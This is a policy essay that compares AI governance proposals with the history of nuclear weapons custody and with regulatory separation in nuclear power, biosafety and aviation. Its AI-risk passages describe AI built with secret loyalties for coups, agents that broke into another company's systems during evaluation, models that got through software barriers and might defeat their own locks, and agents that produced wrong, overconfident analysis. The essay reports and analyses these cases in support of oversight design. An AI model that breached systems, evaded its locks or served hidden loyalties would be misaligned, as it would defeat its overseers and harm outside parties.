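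The military might build the system quickly but be slow to assess it. SCSP expected that using a military base would speed up construction. Basumallik and colleagues recount that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Yet the 2026 defence act gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to finish a framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. The act's definition of a major system excludes those with fewer than 500 users a year and those still in research, so an experimental AGI project could be exempt on both grounds.

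Companies have a financial reason to continue when they ought to stop. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. A government project would have no shareholders, but it could still be competing with a rival country. The commission and SCSP both measured success by whether America beat China, and an official with that goal might dismiss a warning as readily as an executive trying to meet a release date. Barnett and Scher suggest that civilian advisers and public input might make a project less likely to race.

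Company executives answer to boards and investors, and in some matters to regulators. The head of a government project answers to the president, and to Congress if Congress can find out what is happening. A civilian department running an unclassified programme is probably the most accountable option, although its political leaders can still put pressure on their own staff. The comparison favours leaving most training where the skilled people are, and giving outside bodies the power to permit and halt it.

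### The case for government control

Robert Dees, a retired US Army major general, thinks this would leave companies with too much power. After Anthropic refused some military uses of its models, Dees (2026) argued in *A retired general's warning* that the Pentagon rents AI it can't control. Companies train, test and update the models, so their policies give them an effective veto over how the country fights. A company may also change its rules or withdraw a model while forces depend on it. He argues that China's military can adapt open-source models such as DeepSeek's without asking a vendor.

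Dees wants the United States and its closest allies to have open-source models that they can inspect, alter and run themselves, but he would not take over the companies. The government might lead the development or work with companies and trusted research institutions. Elected officials and military leaders would set the limits on use. He compares this with ships and weapons, though private contractors also build many of those, which the government then buys and owns.

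His argument is strongest on custody. If the armed forces rely on a model, it is dangerous for a vendor to be able to switch it off during an operation. But the Pentagon could solve that problem by buying a copy of the weights and the right to run it. Open-sourcing the weights would be a poor way to gain exclusive control, since adversaries could download them too. Custody also wouldn't give the Pentagon the engineers it needs to build the next model.

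Others favour full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with "oligarchs". Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control or state ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason for caution about such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

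### The case against a secret central project

Craig Martell, a critic of a military AGI project, was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, the post that Harrigan would put in charge of AGI preparedness. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, argue that the Manhattan Project is the wrong model because it had a single purpose (Chessen and Martell, 2025). They expect AGI to be useful in many fields, so they think a country would gain most by spreading it through its economy. They also think that knowledge of the underlying methods has spread too far for the government to contain.

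They also argue that a secret, militarised project would concentrate power in a few hands and make the public suspicious of AI. They cite nuclear power, which lost public trust partly through its association with weapons, although they count only 11 deaths from it in the United States over 70 years. They add that a national race would favour China's strengths, because training depends on data centres and electricity, and China builds infrastructure quickly. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise warns that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

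Chessen and Martell still want a large national programme. They model it on Apollo, the civilian and largely public effort to reach the moon. Apollo cost roughly 0.4% of GDP a year, about the same share as the Manhattan Project and equivalent to $100 billion a year today. The programme would pay for energy, data, education, safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. Companies would presumably continue to train most frontier models, but Chessen and Martell don't say who would hold the weights or have the power to halt a training run.

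The disagreement depends on how much a single model could do. If one system could give its owner a decisive military advantage, openness would be reckless and the government could hardly leave the system to a company. If the benefits come slowly from many uses, a secret project would give up a great deal for little gain. Chessen and Martell call the first view dangerous and misguided, but their judgment rests on a forecast. They also accept that expensive models will be national assets that must be protected from theft, so even their open programme would have to keep some things closed.

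### Exclusive access and loyal AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, April 2025) explains why concentrated control might be dangerous even in an established democracy. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, and soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI that could do their jobs would remove this protection, and a very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power.

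They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into the AI that runs military robots, and the robots' security tests would not detect it. Or a few senior people could keep exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development.

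The first danger comes mainly from governments and the second from whoever trains the models. The third could come from either, so moving development from a company to a government would replace some of these risks with others. The three researchers recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and sharing frontier systems among several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

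Four divisions of authority would follow from this argument:

- Auditors who don't work for the builder examine the training data and the finished model for hidden loyalties, and report to Congress as well as the president.
- The people who hold the weights can't order military use, and commanders can't retrain a model or remove its limits.
- Critical military and government systems depend on models from several suppliers, so one corrupted model can't control all of them.
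- Congress, the courts and official watchdogs have access to AI about as capable as the executive's.

The SCSP plan does badly by this standard because the general and the AI czar would both answer to the president. The commission's contracts would preserve several builders, but if the government were the only customer, a few officials could still have exclusive access. Soft nationalisation could have the same result without a change of ownership if an administration controlled who got the newest models and reserved them for itself. Dees's plan would remove the companies' ability to refuse an unlawful use. Voters never gave companies that power, but if they lose it, someone else outside the chain of command should have it.

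Sharing the weights raises the risk of theft, because each extra copy could be stolen. Congress and the courts could use a model without holding a copy, on secure computers that someone else runs, as long as the executive can't cut off their access or read their work.

### Seven ways a national project could fail

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project, racing to build systems far more capable than human experts, could fail. They put them roughly in the order in which they might occur:

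1. The American lead is too small, and China overtakes it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states.
3. The race leads to war, or rivals sabotage one another's projects.
4. Progress stalls because the project needs more computing power than the country has, or because automated research yields too little.
5. The project builds AI that people can't control, either because the problem is too hard or because the project is rushing.
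6. The AI doesn't give the country a decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
7. Government fails: someone uses the AI to seize power, fear of abuse prevents its use, or the measures needed to secure the world are politically impossible.

A better choice of builder could help with the second, fifth and seventh. Strong security makes theft less likely, an independent power to halt work gives engineers more time, and divided control makes a coup harder. It would do much less about the others. Putting a civilian in charge of the American project would not make China slow down, and a rival that feared America was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack no matter who was in charge.

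Barnett and Scher conclude that the United States should not pursue such a project. They argue that safety problems take time to notice and solve, and that a race leaves time for only the easiest ones. Supporters of a race would reply that a rival may build the same system with less care. Barnett and Scher would still prefer an international halt, and they think an existing national project could change course and help enforce one. By then the project might have brought America's developers together, leaving fewer to stop. If the government insisted on racing, Barnett and Scher suggest that aiming for one specific strategic capability might be safer than aiming for superintelligence.

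They acknowledge that a halt is also politically dangerous, because governments would have to centralise control of computing power and could abuse it. They also ask who would decide that a national project had become too dangerous to continue, since the people in charge might have to give up power. Someone outside the project should therefore have the authority to end it. Neither the commission nor SCSP proposed who that should be.

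## Separating those who make a weapon from those who hold and use it

People who have recently called for an AI Manhattan Project say little about what happened to the original. In 1946, a year after the army's project built the first atomic bombs, Congress gave the weapons to a civilian commission. Over the next two decades the commission transferred its weapons to the armed forces in stages, but civilian agencies are still responsible for making American warheads.

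The fullest official account of those handovers is the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once top-secret study released with many figures blacked out. The Defense Department won the argument over custody, so its study's conclusion that the dispute ended in harmony calls for some caution. But the study quotes both sides at length and reports several of the department's own failures.

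### The law of 1946

The US Congress rejected an early bill that would have let serving military officers sit on the governing board of a new atomic energy commission and run its administration. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Act required the president to transfer to the commission all atomic weapons, weapon parts and fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that make a bomb explode.

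The commission could build bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. It kept the finished bombs until he directed it to deliver some to the armed forces. He also decided each year how much fissionable material its plants should produce.

The armed forces had the right to be consulted and to appeal. Their Military Liaison Committee could make recommendations on the development, manufacture, storage and use of bombs, but it had no veto. The commission had to keep the committee fully informed, and the committee had to tell the commission about the War and Navy Departments' atomic work. If the committee thought the commission was harming the forces' ability to do their job, it could complain to the secretaries of the two departments, and either secretary could take the matter to the president for a final decision. An officer also had to head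 the commission's Division of Military Application. Congress oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house.

This gave the maker and the user somewhere to take every serious dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI project would need a similar route for questions that are both technical and strategic.

The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the Act contains nothing on the use of nuclear weapons, although people often cite it as the statutory basis for the president's authority to launch them. In practice, the Act's clause on deliveries gave the president control, because the armed forces had no complete bomb until he released one. In September 1952, President Truman approved a written rule that the president would authorise the defence secretary to use atomic weapons, on whatever conditions the president set.

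### The argument over custody

The military began asking for custody of the bombs almost as soon as it had lost it. In May 1948 the liaison committee defined custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for crew training and scientific study. These duties did not include deciding to use a weapon.

General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that the weapons would be ready in an emergency only if a single military command controlled them. He also argued that crews needed to have handled, assembled and repaired a bomb before they could rely on it in battle. He warned in a memorandum that when two authorities control one function, people may fail to act simply because they are unsure who must do what.

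Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. Specialists had to inspect and test them constantly, and what they learned led to better designs. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, sided with him and conceded only that the commission could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases.

The civilian commission that held the weapons had a weak record of its own. In April 1947 Truman had been shocked to learn that the country had only about 13 bombs, that none was assembled and that no competent team was available to assemble them, which meant nobody could have used them quickly.

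In July 1948, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal asked Truman to transfer the stockpile. Truman refused, citing public policy, the close link between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing arrangement, and the world situation. The two sides then worked on plans for transferring the bombs quickly in an emergency, and the military trained enough people to take over if the president changed his mind.

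By 1950 the military was already doing most of the work of looking after stored bombs. At one permanent storage site, known as Baker, the commission had 11 employees and the military about 500. The military staff guarded, inspected and maintained the bombs under the commission's supervision. The commission didn't have enough staff to do this alone and didn't plan to recruit more. It still had legal custody, so the military needed the president's permission to take a bomb away, but Bradbury's claim that soldiers couldn't maintain one was no longer tenable.

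### Moving the weapons forward

The bombs of this period came in two parts: a casing that held the conventional explosives and electronics, and a separate capsule that held the nuclear material. A bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion without its capsule, which made a gradual handover possible.

After the Korean War began in 1950, Truman let the military store bomb casings in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. The Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear capsules in the United States, and aircraft would fly them out if he approved. This saved scarce transport and made earlier strikes possible, while the president kept a physical check on use.

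In April 1951 Truman released a small number of capsules, which went to Guam that June. Gordon Dean, by then the commission's chairman, had learned only indirectly that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, had asked for them. By the time Dean reached the White House to discuss the request, Truman had already decided to grant it. The commission had physical control of the capsules but no guaranteed say in whether to hand them over.

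President Eisenhower went further in June 1953. He let the military have a capsule for every casing it kept on ships and at bases where the United States could decide alone. Two years later the Joint Chiefs asked to disperse about three-quarters of the expected stockpile. Their commanders planned to use most of their weapons in the first few days of a war, and resupply would be slow. Weapons spread over many bases would also be harder for an enemy to destroy.

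Eisenhower agreed in general, but in August 1955 he ordered that bombs above 600 kilotons, about 40 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, stay in the commission's custody even at military bases. Civilian custodians therefore moved onto the bases and ships. Nobody could insert a capsule into one of these bombs unless a custodian approved and was present.

The arrangement worked badly. Crews had to install a capsule before they loaded the bomb onto an aircraft. If they evacuated a threatened base before the president had approved a transfer, the aircraft would leave with an incomplete weapon and have to land again before it could attack. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian custodian aboard a supply ship might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying.

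According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), a practice alert in June 1955 exposed potentially serious delays in the emergency plan for handing over the remaining weapons, both in authorising the transfer and in notifying the people who had to carry it out. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a procedure under which the commission's custodians would release all their finished weapons once certain military commanders declared a defence emergency, without waiting for his specific approval. This fixed the delay by moving the decision from the president to his commanders. A revised agreement in 1960 allowed only the Joint Chiefs or a higher authority to give the order, and required a code word that the commission and the Pentagon had chosen together.

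Civilians served as custodians on ships for about a year. In 1956 the commission began appointing the ships' own commanding officers as its custodians, and the practice spread to the bases. The same officer now held a bomb on the commission's behalf and might receive orders from the Pentagon to use it. The commission formally kept custody, but a second organisation no longer stood between the commander and the weapon.

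In 1959 Eisenhower transferred all the dispersed weapons to the Defense Department, whatever their yield. That left the department with about 82% of a stockpile that had grown to some 12,300 weapons.

### A delay in 1961

The commission's remaining custody still gave it some influence. On 7 February 1961 its acting chairman told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that the commission would delay a transfer that Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office. The commission doubted that sending more weapons to Europe was wise, and thought that moving others to storage near military bases was eroding civilian control. The Joint Chiefs protested.

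Kennedy approved most of the plan on 20 May but withheld further weapons for allied forces. The commission released one batch and then stopped again to ask what he meant by keeping a "substantial reserve". The dispute lasted until at least late June. It did little immediate harm, because weapons production was well behind schedule, but the Defense Department considered the effect on its strategic war plan critical.

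The commission could delay a presidential order because it held the weapons, although no law gave it a veto. The delay gave a new president time to review his predecessor's decision. A designer who separates custody from command should decide in advance whether the custodian may delay an order, for how long, and who settles the dispute.

By 1966 the commission held only about 1,800 weapons, some 6% of the stockpile, and stored them at military sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving them up, which would cut 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967. By then many warheads were on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time to decide had shrunk from hours to minutes, so a separate custodian for each weapon would have defeated the purpose of keeping it ready.

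The Pentagon denied that any of this weakened civilian control, since the defence secretary was a civilian by law, and so was the president. But the transfers removed an organisation outside the military chain of command that could notice an improper order and object to it.

### From custodians to codes

US law barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons, so a US custodian had to control each weapon held for European allies until the president released it. NATO's definition of custody required that nobody be able to get hold of a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force".

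Newer designs made this separation harder. Many had their nuclear material sealed inside, so a custodian could no longer store the capsule separately. For some missiles, the custodian kept the arming plug instead, a small part the warhead needed to detonate. Inserting the plug would take too long for the systems that had to launch fastest. The Jupiter missile instead needed two keys to launch, one held by an American and the other by an officer of the allied unit.

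In 1960 NATO began keeping some allied aircraft on 15-minute alert with complete American bombs attached, and told the Joint Committee in Congress only afterward. Committee members disagreed about when US custody ended. Representative Chet Holifield accepted that a guard could control a bomb on a parked aircraft, but thought that control ended once the aircraft took off. Senator Clinton Anderson thought the United States lost exclusive custody as soon as the bomb was attached.

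A subcommittee under Holifield toured the European sites late that year. Its report accused the Pentagon of failing to keep Congress informed as the law required, and recommended installing permissive action links on all nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. A permissive action link is a lock built into a weapon that prevents it from arming until someone enters the right code. In April 1962, Kennedy ordered the commission to develop and produce the locks as soon as practicable, with priority for weapons meant for allied forces.

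With a lock of this kind, soldiers can guard, move and maintain a weapon they cannot detonate without the code. A higher authority can keep the code until the president orders an attack. These locks separated possession from the ability to use for many weapons at once, as the capsule and the civilian custodian had done for individual bombs.

The locks replaced only part of civilian custody. Civilian custodians also inspected warheads for corrosion, kept the accounts and told Congress what the forces were doing. When the commission gave up its last weapons in 1967, it kept its part in inspections, quality assurance, major repairs and the replacement of limited-life parts. The locks also spread unevenly, and the navy's submarine-launched missiles went without them for decades.

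### From concept study to dismantling

While the dispute over custody continued, the commission and the Pentagon had to agree on how to divide the work of developing a new weapon. Under Truman's 1952 rules, the Pentagon would state how many weapons it needed and what they had to do, the commission would propose a production rate it could achieve, and the president would choose the programme.

An agreement between the two bodies in March 1953 turned this into a sequence of work, which later developed into today's numbered phases. The commission was broken up in the 1970s, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, now does its share of the work.

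| Phase | Work | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Concept study | Either department, or both |
| 2 and 2A | Feasibility, then design choices and cost | Both, usually with a military service leading the joint group |
| 3 | Development engineering | NNSA for the warhead; the Pentagon for the missile or aircraft |
| 4 | Production engineering | NNSA |
| 5 | First production | NNSA, with the Pentagon reviewing whether the weapon meets its needs |
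| 6 | Full production and service in the stockpile | NNSA makes the warheads and monitors their condition; the armed forces hold them |
| 7 | Retirement | The armed forces return the warheads; NNSA dismantles them |

Each department stays involved when the other takes the lead. The military helps define the weapon years before receiving it, and the designers remain responsible for its condition while it is in service. When the weapon is retired, it goes back to the organisation that knows how to dismantle it.

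Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council in 1986 to coordinate the Departments of Defense and Energy. It succeeded the Military Liaison Committee, which was set up in 1946 and represented the military to the civilian body that held the weapons. The council is instead a joint board chaired by a senior Pentagon official, and defence officials have long held most of the seats. It reviews whether a weapon should move from one phase to the next and tries to match the military's requirements to what the National Nuclear Security Administration can build and afford.

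Coordination remained imperfect. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the departments had not updated a 1997 agreement on the council's duties. Their budget officials also did not regularly attend the meetings that prepared the council's decisions, so it could agree on a weapon without hearing from the people who knew whether there was money for it.

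### Six warheads at Minot

The best-known recent failure of custody happened entirely within the Air Force. On 29 August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, which was to take them to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. None of the missiles should have been armed, but six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood on the airfield overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, and flew to Louisiana the next day. About 36 hours passed before anyone noticed the mistake.

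The Air Force's investigation found that airmen had skipped required checks at several points between the storage building and the flight. They had also worked from an informal schedule that had displaced the official one. A Defense Science Board task force linked the incident to a long decline in the military's attention to nuclear work after the Cold War.

The storage crew, the loading crew and the aircrew each had a chance to find the warheads, but each could assume that somebody earlier had checked. These were handovers between colleagues at one base, so merging two departments would not have removed them. The warheads' coded locks would have made it very hard for a thief to detonate one, but they could not alert anyone that the warheads were missing.

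### What changes when the weapon is a file

When the commission sent a capsule to Guam, it had one capsule fewer, but a developer that gives the Pentagon a copy of a model's weights still has the model. To end the developer's custody, a government would have to make sure that the developer had deleted every copy, which is very difficult to prove. Phase 7 also has no reliable equivalent for AI, because returning a copy doesn't show that the user has kept none.

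Theft of model weights would also be harder to notice. At Minot, six warheads were missing from the store, and a count could have revealed the loss. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing wrong, and the developer would have to find evidence of the copying itself.

Bradbury objected to military custody of the bombs because his scientists needed to study them. Copying removes that objection for AI, since a developer can keep studying a model while the armed forces use an identical copy, at least until one of them retrains it. The argument from readiness is also weaker, because a large file can reach a military data centre far sooner than a 1950s aircraft could reach Guam. The forces may therefore not need to hold every model in peacetime. They would still need to test the software and rehearse the transfer in advance, because the June 1955 alert exposed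 delays in authorisation and notification rather than in transport.

Civilian and military AI are also much harder to separate than civilian and military nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a nuclear power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, which gives inspectors a limit to enforce, whereas an AI system that helps chemists find medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The 1946 Act could define what it was transferring by listing weapons and fissionable material. If a law gave "military models" to one department, that category would be hard to define, since the same model may serve both hospitals and air forces at the same time.

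It would make more sense to hand over authority for a particular deployment, meaning one copy of the model connected to named tools and data for a stated purpose. The rules could then require the armed forces to get permission before connecting a model to a targeting system, but not before using one to summarise documents.

The nuclear division also rested on the assumption that the public faced the greatest danger when someone used the finished weapon. Making bombs was dangerous too, but mainly to the people in the room. Louis Slotin, who took charge of the plutonium for the first nuclear test, died in May 1946 after an accident during an experiment at Los Alamos. OpenAI's agents, however, broke into another company's systems while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents, before there was a finished product to hand over. Copying the 1946 division would put a strong check between the maker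 and the military user, but the maker would still oversee the riskiest part of its own work.

### A permissive action link for AI

Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, calling for the equivalent of a permissive action link for AI, a safety technology that a country would want its competitors to use too. They say the United States shared the original technology with the Soviet Union for this reason.

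The nearest equivalent would be to encrypt the weights so that they run only on approved chips, and only after a separate body supplies a key. The encrypted file would correspond to the bomb casing of 1950, and the key to the capsule. The Pentagon could store a model on its own computers, ready for a crisis, but could not start it alone. A thief who took the file without the key could not use it. Unlike a bomb capsule, the key could also expire after a few weeks, so the user would have to ask for it again.

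Such a lock could therefore remove the need for a civilian guard at every data centre, and much of the need to keep the model physically away from its users. It could give a second body a real veto over starting a system, or over connecting it to weapons if the connection had its own key. Whoever held the key would have the power that the commission exercised in 1961. Dees's objection to vendors would apply to a company that kept the key, which is a reason to give the key to a public body.

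The lock's limits come partly from what it secures. A commander who receives the code for a bomb can do one thing with it, and everyone knows what that is. Unlocking a general model allows thousands of different tasks, and the lock can't block the unlawful ones while permitting the rest. Preventing unlawful use therefore requires continuing supervision, through records of what the model does and people with the authority to stop it.

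Encrypting a model's weights does not protect copies made beforehand, copies that leak after an authorised user has decrypted the model, or weights that a developer has already published. Encryption is also different from the safeguards that developers train into a model's behaviour. Klyman and Piliero observe that people can remove those safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning, meaning further training on chosen examples.

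It would also do little during development, when engineers need the model running and unlocked to train and test it. Unlike a nuclear warhead, a model may also try to defeat its own lock. The models of 2026 have found ways through software barriers that their developers expected to hold, so the key and the system that checks it would have to sit on hardware the model cannot reach.

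## Separating the body that promotes a technology from the body that checks it

While the Atomic Energy Commission was handing its bombs to the armed forces, it was also building up a civilian industry. From 1954 it had to persuade private companies to build nuclear power stations and also decide whether those stations were safe. These two jobs conflict, because each reactor the body refuses is a failure for its promotional side, and an engineer who finds a fault works for the same people who promised that the plant would open. This can cause harm even when everyone is honest, since the evidence about a new technology is often unclear and an organisation's goals affect how it interprets that evidence. AI companies face the same problem when they test their own models.

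### The commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical information about atomic energy and let private companies run reactors under licence. According to a *History* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor safety, the Act gave the Atomic Energy Commission three roles: making weapons, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from radiation. The *History* adds that the Atomic Energy Commission tried to keep the public safe without imposing requirements so heavy that they would stunt the industry.

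A dispute in 1956 showed how hard it was for the US Atomic Energy Commission to both promote nuclear power and check its safety. A group of utilities wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's own panel of outside experts advised that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first kept the panel's letter from the public. In 1957, Congress responded by making the panel permanent and requiring it to publish its reports on licence applications. Fermi 1 later opened, and in 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked its coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

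In 1961 the commission moved its regulators into a separate branch, but both branches still answered to the same five commissioners. The regulators also depended on the promoters for evidence, because the division developing new reactors controlled the money for safety research. Its head, Milton Shaw, cared most about the breeder programme. When small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970 raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core, the regulators had few experiments of their own.

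In 1971 a federal court ruled that the commission was making a mockery of the new law on environmental reviews. Public hearings on emergency cooling began in 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the commission, cross-examined the commission's staff and laboratory scientists, who revealed doubts they had previously expressed only in private. By then even supporters of nuclear power could see that the commission's assurances no longer convinced people.

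According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the two successor agencies, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The new agencies opened on 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulating civilian reactors. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over development and the weapons programme, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office, so it no longer had to rely on experiments run by the body promoting the technology.

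The split did not immediately change how people worked, partly because many of the NRC's staff came from the Atomic Energy Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

More recent critics have complained instead that a regulator with no stake in an industry's success may be too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents but seldom for power stations that are never built. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Another order let the Energy Department authorise some test reactors without an NRC licence, which partly reunites the promotion and regulation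 that Congress separated in 1974.

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 framework as a model for AI, arguing that a single federal regulator gave companies clear rules and helped America lead. But a single regulator doesn't also have to be a promoter, and the NRC is an example. Much of the safety record that the article praises also dates from after 1974.

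### Weapons plants and a board that advises

The 1974 split did not cover the weapons plants. The Energy Department and its predecessor owned them, paid contractors to run them and judged their safety, largely in secret. In 1987 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems at its weapons reactors. The department had also badly contaminated several sites, including Hanford in Washington state, where it made plutonium.

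In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members are appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board can investigate, hold hearings and send recommendations to the energy secretary, but it can't license or close plants. The secretary must say publicly whether the department accepts each recommendation. If the board believes a threat is severe or imminent, it also sends its recommendation to the president.

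This was a compromise. The government didn't want an outside regulator to be able to stop weapons production, but it needed someone who wasn't responsible for meeting production targets to look at the plants. The duty to reply makes it awkward for the secretary to ignore the board, but it is a weaker protection than a licence and depends on the board knowing what is going on. In 2018 the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to its sites, staff and information. Congress overrode the order the following year by giving the board a legal right to prompt and unfettered access.

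### The navy's exception

The US Naval Reactors programme does not separate promotion from safety oversight, yet it has an excellent safety record. It designs the reactors for submarines and aircraft carriers, oversees their construction, trains their operators, sets the safety standards and disposes of the reactors. A single director runs all of this and answers to both the navy and the Energy Department. The programme needs no NRC licence, and the 1988 law keeps it outside the safety board's remit. Its reactors have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident that released dangerous amounts of radiation.

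Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the programme for more than three decades, until 1982. He personally interviewed officers before admitting them, and he put his own representatives in the shipyards to report directly to him. An executive order in 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, gave his successors eight-year terms. A director stays long enough to live with the results of a bad decision, and outlasts most of the officials who might press for a shortcut.

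The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 presented Naval Reactors as a model for NASA. It praised the programme's training, its study of past failures and its encouragement of minority opinions. The programme expected managers to look for objections themselves if nobody disagreed with a proposal. It has also sent new designs to the NRC for advice, so it gets outside criticism even though it makes the final decision.

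An AI company might cite this record to argue that it can check itself, but it would have to explain how it resembled Naval Reactors in other respects. The programme has one customer and no competitors, it changes its designs slowly, and its operators live at sea beside the reactors. AI companies are trying to release new models before their rivals, and much of any harm would fall on people outside the companies. Even in the armed forces, giving one body both roles doesn't guarantee safety. In 1961 a small prototype reactor for the army's own nuclear programme exploded at an Idaho test site, killing its three operators.

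### Pathogens: inspecting one's own laboratories

The US Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola. Two agencies run it and divide the work by hazard. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the health department, covers threats to people, and an inspection service in the agriculture department covers threats to animals and plants. The two agencies share authority over pathogens that threaten both people and animals, and a laboratory holding one of these can register with either agency.

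Both departments also run laboratories that the programme inspects. To reduce this conflict of interest, they agreed that agriculture inspectors would lead inspections of the CDC's laboratories and that the CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's. The Government Accountability Office still found in 2017 that the programme was not fully independent and had not formally assessed the risks of its structure. It compared the programme with Britain's, where a separate health and safety agency inspects the laboratories. It also found that the American programme might not be focusing its inspections on the most dangerous work.

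In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had accidentally sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years without the programme detecting it. The army had tried to kill the bacteria with radiation before shipping them, but its tests had not shown that some survived. Separate inspectors might also have missed the problem if they had trusted the same tests.

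Different rules cover experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Under a 2017 framework, the health department's funding agencies decided which proposals to refer to a departmental review panel, and they referred only a handful. The agencies that wanted to fund the research therefore chose what the reviewers saw. Privately funded laboratories could avoid this review.

The government adopted a broader policy in 2024, but President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. He suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until the new policy was ready. His science office had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline that September. Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research that has no federal funding, and doing so might need new legislation.

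### Boeing's employees as the regulator's eyes

The Federal Aviation Administration used to have a duty to promote aviation as well as make it safe. Congress removed the promotional duty in 1996, after an airliner crashed in Florida. But the agency already relied on manufacturers' employees to do part of its work. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every component of a new aircraft, so it authorises some company employees, who stay on the company's payroll, to make findings on its behalf.

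Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger. Its MCAS software could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about this change.

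About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 Boeing employees who had this delegated authority. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known about problems without telling the FAA, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists to suit Boeing.

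Congress kept delegation because the FAA still needed the companies' expertise. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work, prohibited companies from interfering with them, and gave the agency more control over safety-critical features. The law addresses divided loyalty and missing information, which are also problems in AI companies.

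### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and give them about the same access as its employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies had previously let outsiders test their models, but usually only briefly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood spent only six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

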